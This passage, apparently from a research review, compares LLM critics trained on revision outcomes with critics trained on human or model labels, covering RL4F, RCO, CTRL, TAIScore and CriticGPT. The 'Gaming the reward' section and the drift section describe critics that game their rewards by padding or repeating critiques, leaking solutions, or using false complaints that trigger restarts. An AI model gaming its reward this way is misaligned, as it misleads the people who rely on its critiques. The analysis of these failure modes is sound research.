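Every critique in a group concerns the same program, so comparing them removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. Without the comparison, training would reinforce almost any critique on an easy problem, because almost any would score 1.

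Luck still affects the comparison. If four critiques are equally good and each has a 50% chance of success, their scores will differ in 14 out of 16 cases, and training will reinforce some of them by chance. These errors tend to cancel out over many problems. Sampling several revisions for each critique also helps. For a critique that succeeds half the time, the standard error of its average score falls from 0.5 with one revision to 0.22 with five.

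Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts is noisy because a right verdict gets full credit even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. Scoring several revisions as well can reduce this noise. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) adds a second reward based on how many of several sampled revisions are correct. With both rewards, the model produced better critiques and better answers of its own than with the verdict reward alone. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both verdicts and revisions.

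### RCO: asking a judge

Most writing tasks have no tests, and a single reference answer is a poor standard when many answers would be good. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) instead used a judge model to decide whether each revision was better than the original. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), covers dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code.

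For each answer, the critic writes four critiques. The solver revises the answer five times after each critique, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the original. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The judge makes each comparison twice, once with each text first, because language models often favour a text for its position. A judge that always chose the first text would give every revision one win and one loss, which averages to 0.5.

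The average of the ten results is the critique utility. It estimates the probability that the judge will prefer a revision based on this critique to the original answer. For a critique with 7 wins, 2 ties and 1 loss,

critique utility = (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.8.

Critique utility measures how often a critique leads to a better answer, not how much better the answer is. If advice to fix a misspelt name leads to a better answer in all ten comparisons, it scores 1. If advice to rebuild a confused argument leads to seven much better answers and three failures, it scores only 0.7.

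RCO doesn't sample new critiques as training proceeds. Yu and colleagues collect all the critiques and their scores first, then adjust the critic to fit them. They start from the standard result that the best critic, given a penalty β for moving away from the starting critic π₀, satisfies

log( π(c) / π₀(c) ) = CU(c) / β − log Z,

where CU is the critique utility, Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and every probability is conditional on the task and the answer. They estimate Z as the average of exp(CU/β) over the four critiques. Training then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

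If the four critiques have utilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.1, as in the study, training aims to make the first critique 3.1 times as probable as before, the middle two 0.42 times and the last 0.06 times. RCO uses the size of the gap between critiques, whereas DPO would use only which one was better. If all four utilities are equal, every target is 1 and the critic learns nothing, as in GRPO.

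### The computing cost

Outcome training saves human labour but uses a great deal of computation, most of it outside the critic. To train one critic with RCO, Yu and colleagues used 8,000 answers:

- 8,000 answers × 4 critiques = 32,000 critiques
- 32,000 critiques × 5 revisions = 160,000 revisions
- 160,000 revisions × 2 orders = 320,000 judgments

Training five critics this way required a model with 72 billion parameters to judge 1.6 million comparisons. A person judging one comparison a minute would have needed more than 5,300 hours for each critic.

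The smallest critic, with 7 billion parameters, took six hours to train on four NVIDIA H800 processors. A version trained on the judge's direct preferences between critiques took four and a half hours. These times seem to cover only the training, not producing the revisions and judgments.

Yu and colleagues also tried smaller samples, down to two critiques per answer and one revision per critique. That needs 32,000 judgments, a tenth of the full number. The critics became slightly but consistently worse, though they still led to better revisions than critics trained on the judge's direct preferences. Far fewer judgments may therefore be enough to get most of the benefit.

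CTRL needs no judge, but its critic has to write new critiques throughout training. Two passes through 18,820 problems, with four initial programs per problem and eight critiques per program, require about 1.2 million critiques. For each critique, the solver has to write a new program, which then has to be tested. RL4F similarly requires a revision from GPT-3 for each critique its small critic writes.

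### Credit for the wrong critique

Sampling more revisions tends to average out luck in the reward, but it doesn't remove every error. For example, the critic won't learn to leave out a false objection that never changes what the solver does, however many revisions are sampled.

One of the sample critiques published with CTRL shows how a false claim could earn credit. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k 0s or at most k 1s. The solver's program counts each kind correctly and adds the two totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. Subtracting the overlap would fix this. The critique mentions the overlap but also falsely claims that the program doesn't consider every possible substring, and it advises checking them all with nested loops. A program written that way would give the right answer, so a test-based reward would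 credit the false claim along with the true one.

The rewritten program would also be slower. On the benchmark this example comes from, 16.61% of the programs revised with CTRL's critiques ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the original programs. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions, but advice to replace a fast method with a simple slow one may also contribute. Running out of time normally counts as a failure, so training discourages this advice when the time limit is strict.

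The solver may also improve an answer without needing the critique, as it does in direct refinement. In one RL4F example, the critic wrote only that a summary was missing important information and that its first sentence "should be more specific". GPT-3 then added several relevant details from the passage, although the critique hadn't named any of them.

In GRPO, subtracting the score of a revision made without a critique would not change the advantages, because the same number would be subtracted from every score in the group and the advantages depend only on the differences between scores. Comparing scores within the group already discounts improvements that the solver makes regardless of which critique it receives. But when the solver finds the error unaided on some attempts and misses it on others, this comparison can't show which critiques helped.

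A good critique can also go unrewarded. In one of RL4F's sorting examples, the critic correctly identified that "injustice" had replaced "unjust", but GPT-3 returned the list unchanged. In a plan for riding a bus, the critic's feedback was that you have to be at the bus stop first. GPT-3 added a step for walking there, but put it after the step for riding the bus.

Kim and colleagues found more of these failures when a critique recommended several connected changes. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, a 32-billion-parameter critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the rival's motives, the climax and the ending together, while an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested separate changes, such as adding a rival. A judge rated the larger critic's critique higher for quality, at 9.00 out of 10 against 8.33. But the solver followed the smaller critic's advice much more closely, scoring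 8.75 compared with 3.50 for the larger critic's advice. They chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show that smaller critics are generally better.

Such a low reward is appropriate if the critic will only ever advise this solver, because the critic should then learn to give advice the solver can follow. But if people will read its critiques to find errors, the reward is a mistake, because it trains the critic to leave out true and important objections that the solver can't use.

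To assign credit more precisely, Kim and colleagues gave the judge the critique as well as the two answers. The judge first rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed it, whether that aspect of the answer improved, and whether the critique and the revision kept to the original task. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which serves as the critic's reward. They compared this reward with a plain outcome reward, for which the same judge saw only the two answers and scored the revision 1, 0.5 or 0. With the same solver and first answers, revisions improved by 2.78 points with the critic trained on TAIScore and by 2.11 with the one trained on outcomes alone.

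Some of the difference may come from the scoring scale rather than from better credit. A ten-point scale produces fewer ties within a group of four than a three-value scale, so the critic trained on TAIScore probably had more examples to learn from. The method also requires the judge to recognise a real weakness, which human raters sometimes fail to do.

Because the reward depends on one solver's behaviour, the critic adapts to that solver. Kim and colleagues used TAIScore to train three critics, each for a different solver, then used each critic to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's writing score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with one trained for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 2.29 with one trained for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Much of what a critic learns therefore carries over to other solvers. CTRL's critic also helped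 GPT-4o, a stronger solver than the one it had trained with. But a critic can become less suited to its solver as the solver improves, so Kim and colleagues also tried alternating between training the critic and training the solver.

A reward based only on revisions can also make a critic too cautious or too aggressive. Xi and colleagues saw both problems, depending on how they calculated the reward, and added a separate training stage for verdicts.

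### Drift away from readable language

The objective doesn't require a critique to make sense to a person. If a string of odd words happened to make the solver revise well, training would reinforce it. Researchers use the term "semantic drift" for a gradual move away from ordinary language.

In RL4F, Akyürek and colleagues checked whether the critic's feedback drifted away from natural language and saw little drift. Nearly all the critiques of sorted lists and plans were grammatical. The researchers suggested that GPT-3 might respond better to natural language than to gibberish, in which case the reward itself would favour readable critiques, but they didn't test this. PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting critic probably also helped. They added no safeguard specifically against drift and listed this as a limitation of the method.

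The critiques of summaries were worse. They were often repetitive or contained only a request for a better answer. One included the sentence "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." This wouldn't help a person find the error, but it is readable, so a check for fluent language wouldn't catch the decline.

A critique can also be fluent and specific without describing a real error. In principle, a critic could learn that a certain false complaint reliably makes the solver start again, and use it whenever starting again would help. Someone would have to check the complaint against the answer to discover this.

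### How much the judge matters

When a model supplies the reward, the critic is trained partly on that model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic with six different judges. They measured each judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. GPT-4 then compared the revisions with the originals, which gives a critique utility (here out of 100), and rated the revisions from 1 to 10.

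| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy | Critique utility | Revision rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained critic) | – | 75.8 | 6.33 |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 | 6.38 |
| The critic's own starting model | 69.7% | 82.6 | 6.62 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 | 6.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3 | 6.62 |
| Skywork critic | 89.3% | 83.9 | 6.55 |
| InternLM2 reward model | 90.1% | 83.6 | 6.59 |

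PairRM was barely better than guessing on RewardBench, and its critic improved little. Among the other judges, higher accuracy didn't lead to a better critic. The Skywork figure of 83.9 may be a misprint, since its five reported task utilities average 81.5, but correcting the figure wouldn't change this pattern.

The model the critic was trained from was a surprisingly good judge. Choosing the better of two answers may be easier than explaining what is wrong with one, and averaging ten judgments reduces random error. If this holds elsewhere, outcome training on writing tasks may not need a judge stronger than the critic.

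Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every judgment. If a judge is biased toward longer answers, critiques that call for more detail will win consistently. Since GPT-4 also assessed the results, the comparison could miss any bias that GPT-4 shares with the training judges.

Kim and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-120B, against Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. Both models scored 800 revisions, four for each of 200 writing tasks. When both preferred one of two revisions, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also shared a top choice for 89.5% of the tasks, though ties for first place made this easier. The reward therefore reflects more than gpt-oss-120B's particular preferences, but using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge would have reversed more than a fifth of the comparisons in which both models had a preference.

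### Gaming the reward

A critic games its reward when it learns to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Two projects from 2026 dealt with this problem in models closely related to outcome-trained critics.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba rewarded explanations for resembling human critiques. When the reward counted only how many of the human points a model covered, the model learned to make far too many points. Penalising unmatched points worked for a while, but with longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its similarity reward rose while its reward for choosing the better answer fell. The team then instructed the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition first.

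This was a reward for matching labels, so it isn't evidence that outcome rewards have the same flaw. Under an outcome reward, repeating an objection earns more reward only if it makes the solver revise better. But the critic can take a different shortcut by working out the answer and putting it in the critique for the solver to copy.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) guards against this shortcut in a model that rewrites a question before the solver sees it. The reward is

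R = R_acc − λ R_leak,

where R_acc is 1 if the solver answers correctly, R_leak is 1 if the rewritten question gives too much away, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To detect a leak, a judge model measures the perplexity of the correct answer, meaning how unexpected its words are, given first the original question and then the rewritten one. If the perplexity fell from 50 to 2, the answer would have become 25 times less surprising by this measure. The penalty applies when the ratio passes a chosen threshold.

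CTRL relies only on a prompt instruction to keep the critic from giving direct solutions. The tests don't check whether the critic follows it, so a critique containing a complete working program would earn full reward if the solver copied it. A programmer might find such a critique useful, but a critic that had learned to solve tasks instead of examining answers would be little help with tasks it couldn't solve itself, including those where the solver is the stronger model.

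## Which kind of critic leads to better revisions?

Critics trained on outcomes led to better revisions in nearly every direct comparison, as expected, since their training rewards them for good revisions. Their lead ranged from large to barely measurable. Only one of these studies compared them with a critic trained on human critiques. In the others, a language model or a program supplied the comparison critic's labels.

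### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For a fair comparison, both critics should start from the same base model. Shepherd has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, while CTRL has 32 billion and dates from 2025, so comparing them would mostly measure two years of progress in language models. Both critics should also comment on the same answers, because poor first answers leave more room for improvement. The same solver should revise those answers, because a stronger solver gets more out of the same critique. If one critic chooses among many drafts of its critique, as CriticGPT does, the other should too.

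The amount of training is the hardest condition to match. Outcome training usually starts from a critic already trained by imitation, so the outcome-trained critic has seen more examples and gone through more updates. To rule out extra training as the reason for its lead, researchers would need to compare it with a critic that continued imitation training for just as long. The main results for RL4F and CTRL don't include such a critic.

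Four studies compare critics fairly enough to be useful. Each tests a critic trained on revision outcomes against one built from the same base model but not trained on those outcomes.

| Study | What the rival critic learned from | Who supplied the labels | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Critiques to imitate | People for plans and summaries, a program for sorting | The outcome-trained critic trained for longer and on extra data |
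| Yu and colleagues | Judgments of which critique is better | Qwen2.5-72B | The training objective and the number of judgments |
| Xie and colleagues | Critiques to imitate | The untrained critic, with help from test results | The outcome-trained critic trained for longer |
| Kim and colleagues | Scores for the quality of a critique | gpt-oss-120B | Little besides the reward |

### Imitating people, then training on outcomes

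RL4F is the only one of the four with human-written critiques. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-3 revise the same first answers each time, changing only the source of the critique. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100, which measure single-word overlap with the reference answer.

| Source of the critique | Plans | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refinement ("Improve the answer.") | 15.8 | 54.3 |
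| Critic that imitates human critiques | 19.4 | 53.2 |
| Same critic after outcome training | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| Human critiques | 40.7 | 58.3 |

Outcome training added 2.7 points on plans and 1.9 on summaries. Before that training, the summary critic did slightly worse than direct refinement, even though it had been trained to imitate more than 14,000 human critiques. Afterward, it did only 0.8 points better than direct refinement.

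Human critiques still did much better. Outcome training closed about 13% of the gap between the imitating critic and the human critiques on plans, and about 37% on summaries. The comparison favours the human critiques, though. In the planning data, each one suggests a fix to a plan whose correct version is already known, and the people who criticised summaries also wrote improved ones. Their critiques therefore probably pointed towards the reference text used for ROUGE scoring.

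ROUGE was also the reward that PPO trained the critic to raise, which imitation had never done, so some improvement was likely even if the revisions were no better. The researchers also used BLEURT and BERTScore, which compare texts with the help of a trained language model and depend less on exact wording. BLEURT, for which higher is better and negative scores are normal, rose from −1.02 to −0.92 on plans and from 0.06 to 0.10 on summaries. BERTScore rose from 86.99 to 87.23 on plans and from 92.9 to 93.6 on summaries. The gains therefore don't come only from copying the reference's vocabulary, but all three measures reward closeness to a reference answer.

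People's critiques are also less useful when they don't fit the answer. The researchers tried MemPrompt, which retrieves a stored human critique written about a similar task and gives it to GPT-3. With these retrieved critiques, summaries scored only 48.8, well below direct refinement, and plans scored 16.9. MemPrompt did beat RL4F on BERTScore for plans, but the researchers traced this to seven test plans that differed from training plans by a single word, such as "noodle".

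The researchers trained models with 60 million to 770 million parameters to critique plans. Larger critics led to clearly better revisions when they were trained on outcomes, but not when they were trained to imitate human critiques. There were only 253 human critiques of plans, so a larger model may have had little more to learn from them. Even the largest of these critics is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not hold for larger models.

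The gap between the two critics was by far the largest on sorting, but the imitating critic was trained on critiques written by a program, so the result doesn't bear on human labels. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at its first attempt. After reading the imitating critic's comments it got only 38.9% right, because that critic had learned to describe mistakes GPT-3 rarely made. Outcome training raised the figure to 66.1%, but most of that 27-point gain only reversed the drop caused by imitation. Direct refinement, which used just the instruction "Improve the answer," reached 65.9%, or about two fewer correct lists out of the 1,000 tested.

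The RL4F critic was a little more useful over several rounds. Its repeated critiques led to as many as seven further corrections, whereas repeated direct refinement fixed nothing new and sometimes scrambled lists that were already in order. GPT-3 reached 75.9% when given accurate critiques, so it could have made use of better critiques.

### Rewarding revisions instead of preferred critiques

Yu and colleagues compared RCO with training on critique preferences, but the preferences came from a language model rather than people. Each answer had four critiques. Qwen2.5-72B chose the better of the first two and the better of the last two, and the researchers used DPO to train a critic on those choices. The same model had also compared the revisions for RCO, so both critics depended on its judgments, whether of critiques or of revised answers.

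For the test, the researchers took 2,500 prompts from datasets they hadn't used in training. Five solvers answered them, and each solver revised its answer once after each critique. GPT-4's judgments again gave the critique utility, out of 100. On separate benchmarks with known answers or tests, the researchers also measured the accuracy of the revisions. These are the results for critics that started as LLaMA-3-8B:

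| Source of the critique | Utility | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP+ | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | – | 17.10% | 42.05% | 32.85% | 27.65% |
| Direct refinement | 72.6 | 22.91% | 54.42% | 36.50% | 29.60% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 25.36% | 58.11% | 37.73% | 25.47% |
| Critique-preference training | 72.9 | 21.91% | 60.79% | 39.63% | 25.76% |
| Outcome training | 84.3 | 32.31% | 70.97% | 40.34% | 30.06% |

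MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, MBPP+ short programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond graduate-level science questions. Outcome training had the best result in every column. It beat preference training by about ten points on both mathematics sets, but by only 0.71 points on the programming tasks. On the science questions, it beat direct refinement by less than half a point, and revision was less useful with either of the other two critics than with no critique.

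Preference training lowered this critic's utility from 75.8 to 72.9, about level with direct refinement. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other starting models. Preference training raised the utility of three by 1.5 to 10.2 points and left the fourth unchanged. All five preference-trained critics still scored close to direct refinement, between 72.3 and 74.2, while the outcome-trained critics scored between 78.8 and 84.3. The outcome-trained critics' lead was smallest, at about five points, for Auto-J and UltraCM, which other teams had already trained to write critiques.

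The result also depended on the solver. With LLaMA-3-70B, the strongest of the five solvers, revisions based on the preference-trained critics' comments were worse than direct refinement, while outcome-trained critics still helped. With smaller solvers, the outcome-trained critics were only slightly better than the preference-trained ones. A strong solver can find many of its own mistakes, so a mediocre critique may do little except distract it.

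Part of the advantage may come from how the two critics were trained. The preference-trained critic learned from only about 16,000 choices between critiques, but RCO kept its lead with a tenth of its usual judgments, so the number of labels probably isn't the main cause. The training objectives also differed. The researchers could have tested the effect of this difference by training both critics with DPO and choosing one critic's pairs by revision success.

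### What people thought of the critiques and revisions

GPT-4 scored the revisions in the main test, and it may share some of Qwen's preferences. Yu and colleagues therefore had people compare the two LLaMA-3-8B critics on 200 answers, 40 for each type of task. The evaluators compared the critiques, then the revisions LLaMA-2-7B wrote using them. The figures below are the outcome-trained critic's win rate minus its loss rate against the preference-trained critic.

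| Task | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | −17.5 | −7.5 |
| Summaries | +20.0 | +10.0 |
| Question answering | −7.5 | +10.0 |
| Mathematics | +20.0 | +37.5 |
| Code | +27.5 | +52.5 |
| Overall | +8.5 | +20.5 |

The outcome-trained critic's critiques won 76 comparisons and lost 59, with 65 ties. If the evaluators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in six. The revisions based on those critiques won 95 comparisons and lost 54, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in a thousand if the evaluators had no preference. So there is good evidence that people preferred the revisions, but only weak evidence that they preferred the critiques.

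Dialogue was the exception, with the preference-trained critic ahead on both measures. Its revisions won 17 comparisons and lost 14, too few to establish that outcome training is worse for conversation. But in GPT-4's critique utility scores, outcome training had its largest lead over preference training on dialogue (87.0 to 68.7). The two tests used different prompts, and GPT-4 compared each revision with the original, whereas people compared the two revisions with each other. Even so, the conflict is a reason to be careful with GPT-4's scores on tasks that have no correct answer.

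The human evaluation also showed that a critique people like may not produce a revision they like. It also compared the outcome-trained critic with its untrained version and with the much larger LLaMA-3-70B. The outcome-trained critic's critiques beat the untrained version's by 31 points and LLaMA-3-70B's by 50.5. But the revisions based on its critiques won by similar margins against all three other critics: 22.5 points against the untrained critic, 20.5 against the preference-trained critic and 19.5 against LLaMA-3-70B.

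Preference training had apparently taught the critic to write critiques that people find better, without making them more useful to the solver. It narrowed the gap with the outcome-trained critic from 31 points to 8.5 on the critiques themselves, but only from 22.5 to 20.5 on revisions.

Evaluators also chose accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructiveness (suggestions and detailed steps for revising) as the main reason for each preference. They tended to describe the outcome-trained critic as correct, clear and constructive. The preference-trained critic often gave a richer analysis of the errors, but its suggestions were vaguer, and it sometimes criticised the wrong thing. LLaMA-2-7B, a weak solver, probably needed to know which sentence to change and how, though a reader may value a thorough account of everything wrong with an essay.

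A critic trained on human ratings could have the same weakness, because raters who only read critiques never see whether a solver can follow them. But the result doesn't apply directly to CriticGPT, whose raters knew which bug the contractor had inserted and could check whether a critique described it. Qwen had to compare two critiques without that information, so its labels may have rewarded critiques that sounded thorough but missed a bug, which CriticGPT's raters would have noticed.

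### Separating imitation from the outcome reward

In CTRL, which used no human labels, training the critic with an outcome reward led to better revisions. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, 7.88% of the solver's first programs passed. Critiques from the untrained critic raised the pass rate to 8.36%. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the critic to imitate critiques based on test results, but the pass rate stayed at 8.36%. Further training with the outcome reward raised it to 11.76%.

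Imitation therefore did not improve accuracy on this benchmark. About two thirds of the later gain came from the solver no longer breaking correct programs, and the rest came from it repairing more faulty ones.

Training the critic with CTRL also led to larger revisions. On a scale where 1 means identical code, revised programs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.313 with CTRL, compared with 0.482 with the untrained critic. The researchers suggest that the trained critic was more likely to recommend a new structure when a local edit wouldn't be enough.

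CTRL's lead grew over repeated rounds. After five rounds of critique and revision, the solver passed 16.24% of the problems with CTRL as the critic, 12.48% with GPT-4o and 9.21% with the untrained critic. CTRL was trained only on single rounds.

The differences were smaller on two other benchmarks. With the original solver, CTRL raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, from 30.54% to 33.21%, about one point more than the untrained critic did. On MBPP+, it raised accuracy from 77.83% to 78.84%, while the untrained critic made no difference.

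With GPT-4o as the solver, CTRL raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. But it was the least useful of the three critics on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy rose from 32.32% to 33.39% with CTRL, to 34.82% when GPT-4o criticised its own work, and to 35.36% with the untrained critic. Averaged over all three benchmarks, accuracy was still slightly higher with CTRL (44.75%) than with the untrained critic (44.09%). An outcome-trained critic can evidently lose its advantage with a solver it didn't train with.

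The published comparison doesn't include direct refinement, but the solver made a second attempt with both the critic trained by imitation and the critic trained on outcomes. The 3.4-point difference between them therefore comes from the combination of the outcome reward and the additional training.

### Three rewards for the same critic

Kim and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of reward signals. They trained a Qwen3-8B critic with three different rewards, all from gpt-oss-120B: TAIScore, the plain outcome reward, and a critique-quality reward. For the critique-quality reward, gpt-oss-120B rated the critique without seeing any revision. This reward resembles CriticGPT's, but with a language model in place of human raters.

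The researchers then gave the same solver the same first answers and changed only the critiques. On WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100, the revisions improved by these amounts:

| Source of the critique | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Direct refinement | 0.97 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on outcomes | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | 2.78 |

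The critic trained on outcomes beat the critic trained on critique quality by only 0.21 points. The solver gained 0.97 points without a critique. Subtracting that leaves 1.14 points for outcome training and 0.93 for critique-quality training, so a reward that didn't depend on revisions still produced about four fifths of the gain from outcome training. Both 8-billion-parameter critics were more useful than the untrained 120-billion-parameter model that had judged their work.

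This gap is much smaller than the one Yu and colleagues found. One possible reason is the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues asked the judge whether a critique was valid, specific, important and actionable, whereas the preference-trained critic in the RCO study tended to make vague suggestions. If so, asking better questions about the critique might provide a good part of the benefit of outcome training. This is a guess, since the judge, the solver and the tasks were also different.

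A second experiment did not clearly favor either reward. The researchers used each critic to produce revisions, kept the ones that a judge preferred to the original answers, and trained the solver on 6,000 of them. They then tested the solver's first attempts without a critic. The solver trained on revisions from the outcome-trained critic scored higher on WritingBench (75.63 to 75.18) and included slightly more of the expected points in research reports (74.37% to 74.19%). The solver trained on revisions from the critique-quality critic scored higher on a test of long creative texts (49.75 to 45.14), although repeated runs on that test varied by several points.

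This experiment is a weaker test of critics, since the researchers discarded revisions that made an answer worse. TAIScore beat both simpler rewards on all six measures. Three students also compared texts for 50 of the writing prompts without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the text from the solver taught with the TAIScore critic in 35 cases, and the text from the solver taught with untrained gpt-oss-120B in 7. The students did not compare the outcome reward with the critique-quality reward.

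### The best case for human labels

None of these comparisons used a large, modern collection of human critiques such as HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a critic on HelpSteer3, and it led to some of the largest gains of any label-trained critic. The critic wrote ten critiques of each answer. A second model they trained, the editor, received up to three of these, excluding any that described the answer as perfect.

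On Arena Hard, an automatically scored set of difficult user requests, this system raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. On MT Bench, which has easier requests, the score rose from 8.29 to 9.07 out of 10. The critic and the editor started as the same model that wrote the answers, so the improvement didn't depend on help from a stronger model. When a better model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, wrote the answers, the Arena Hard score rose less, from 85.0 to 87.0.

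Critic and editor share the credit for these gains. Wang and colleagues took the system apart for the Nemotron solver:

| Who criticises | Who revises | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 85.0 |
| The solver itself | The solver itself | 84.6 |
| Trained critic | The solver itself | 85.4 |
| Nobody | Trained editor | 84.5 |
| Trained critic | Trained editor | 86.4 |
| Trained critic | Trained editor with reinforcement learning | 87.0 |

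When the solver revised its own answers, as in the RL4F and CTRL experiments, the label-trained critic raised the score by only 0.4 points over no revision. With an editor that had learned to use such critiques, the gain was 1.9 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the ranking of neighbouring rows is uncertain. But the pattern fits the RCO study's complaint that a solver may not be able to use human-style critiques. Outcome training addresses this by adapting the critic to the solver, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the model that receives the critiques.

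Reinforcement learning helped the editor because imitation training had taught it to copy too much of the original text. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so a model trained to imitate them can predict most of the words correctly by copying. Before reinforcement learning, the editor returned about 30% of answers completely unchanged, even when the critique listed clear faults.

The critiques did not help with simple requests. On AlpacaEval, which includes questions such as how the US states got their names, the editor scored 67.4 without critiques and 64.4 with them. The researchers concluded that feedback helps mainly on harder tasks, where an editor needs to be told what to fix.

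The system improved further with more computation. Wang and colleagues had the solver write eight answers to each request, gave the editor 16 useful critiques of each answer, and used a reward model to choose the best revision. This scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Sampling 16 answers and choosing the best, with no critic or editor, generated a similar amount of text and scored 88.5. Replacing the reward model with a newer one raised the full system's score to 92.7, slightly above that of DeepSeek R1, a leading open model in early 2025.

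Three people per prompt then compared the full system's answers with the solver's ordinary ones. Of 44 usable prompts, the system's answer was better on 16, about the same on 21 and worse on 7. This is encouraging for a label-trained critic, but the editor and the selection among several candidates also improved these answers. Nobody has published an experiment that replaces the label-trained critic with an outcome-trained one and keeps everything else the same.

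### A 2026 test with human critiques

The closest 2026 experiment tested models that compare two answers and explain which is better. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compared their model, which learned partly from HelpSteer3's human critiques, with a version trained on the same data but rewarded only for choosing the better answer. They call that version "outcome-only", but "outcome" here means the choice of answer, and neither version's reward depended on a revision.

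They then tested the explanations as critiques. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each task, the version trained with human critiques selected the best two, and each version criticised those two. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critiques to write a new answer and was told to make only the changes they called for.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval+ (code) | Arena Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 62.92% | 77.13% | 3.39% |
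| Revised after critiques from the "outcome-only" version | 67.01% | 82.32% | 6.55% |
| Revised after critiques from the version trained with human critiques | 68.40% | 87.20% | 7.03% |

Human critiques led to better revisions on all three benchmarks, with the largest difference, almost five points, in code. The improvement over the first answers is harder to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which revised them, is far stronger than the model that wrote them and could have corrected many mistakes without a critique. The comparison between the two versions is fairer because Gemini revised the same selected answers for both.

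The wording of the critiques helps to explain the difference. On a set of test examples, the version trained with human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the other version used 1,633. It also wrote "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often, while the other used more general praise, such as "comprehensive" and "clear". An editor can act on a critique that calls a step incorrect, but general praise doesn't identify anything to change. Li and colleagues have since reported making better use of the same human critiques, but their main tests measure how often a model picks the better answer, which doesn't show whether its critiques would improve an answer.

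## Which kind of critic finds more real errors?

The evidence is most direct for label-trained critics, because their developers asked people whether a critique named a real fault. The developers of outcome-trained critics mostly measured revisions and verdicts. No published study seems to have tested both kinds of critic on the same error-finding task, so any comparison is indirect.

### CriticGPT on known bugs

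McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones that raters had already caught. Contractors saw a description of the bug and compared the critiques. They didn't know who or what had written each critique, and none rated their own.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors paid to review the same code, but so did ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. Only the gap between CriticGPT and ChatGPT therefore shows the value of training on ratings. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

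To measure that gap, the team trained critics of several sizes, without the search, and compared them with ChatGPT models. The trained critics missed inserted bugs much less often. Larger ChatGPT models missed fewer than smaller ones, and by extending that trend, the researchers estimated that a ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had mostly trained on.

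On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both figures are well above 50%, with margins of error of two to three points, but preferences also reflect style and conciseness. The contractors separately judged whether each critique had missed any clear and severe problem. CriticGPT did better than ChatGPT on this measure with the search, but could do worse without it. The researchers thought CriticGPT had become more cautious, and it had also trained with less computation than the production version of ChatGPT. When they trained a version of ChatGPT with an amount of computation closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT beat it on both recall and precision, even without the search. This is the best evidence that ratings of critiques, not just extra training, help a model find real errors.

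One published sample shows the kind of error CriticGPT could find. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would pass the check, and that symbolic links could also get around it.

The critics were much less useful on hard competition problems. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code, and the critiques didn't significantly help them. This was an early critic without the search, and the researchers suspected an imbalance in computation, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart but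 only one critique per solution. On such problems, human ratings would probably be a poorer training signal than the tests CTRL used, because the raters couldn't easily tell which critiques were right.

### Answers that a rater had called flawless

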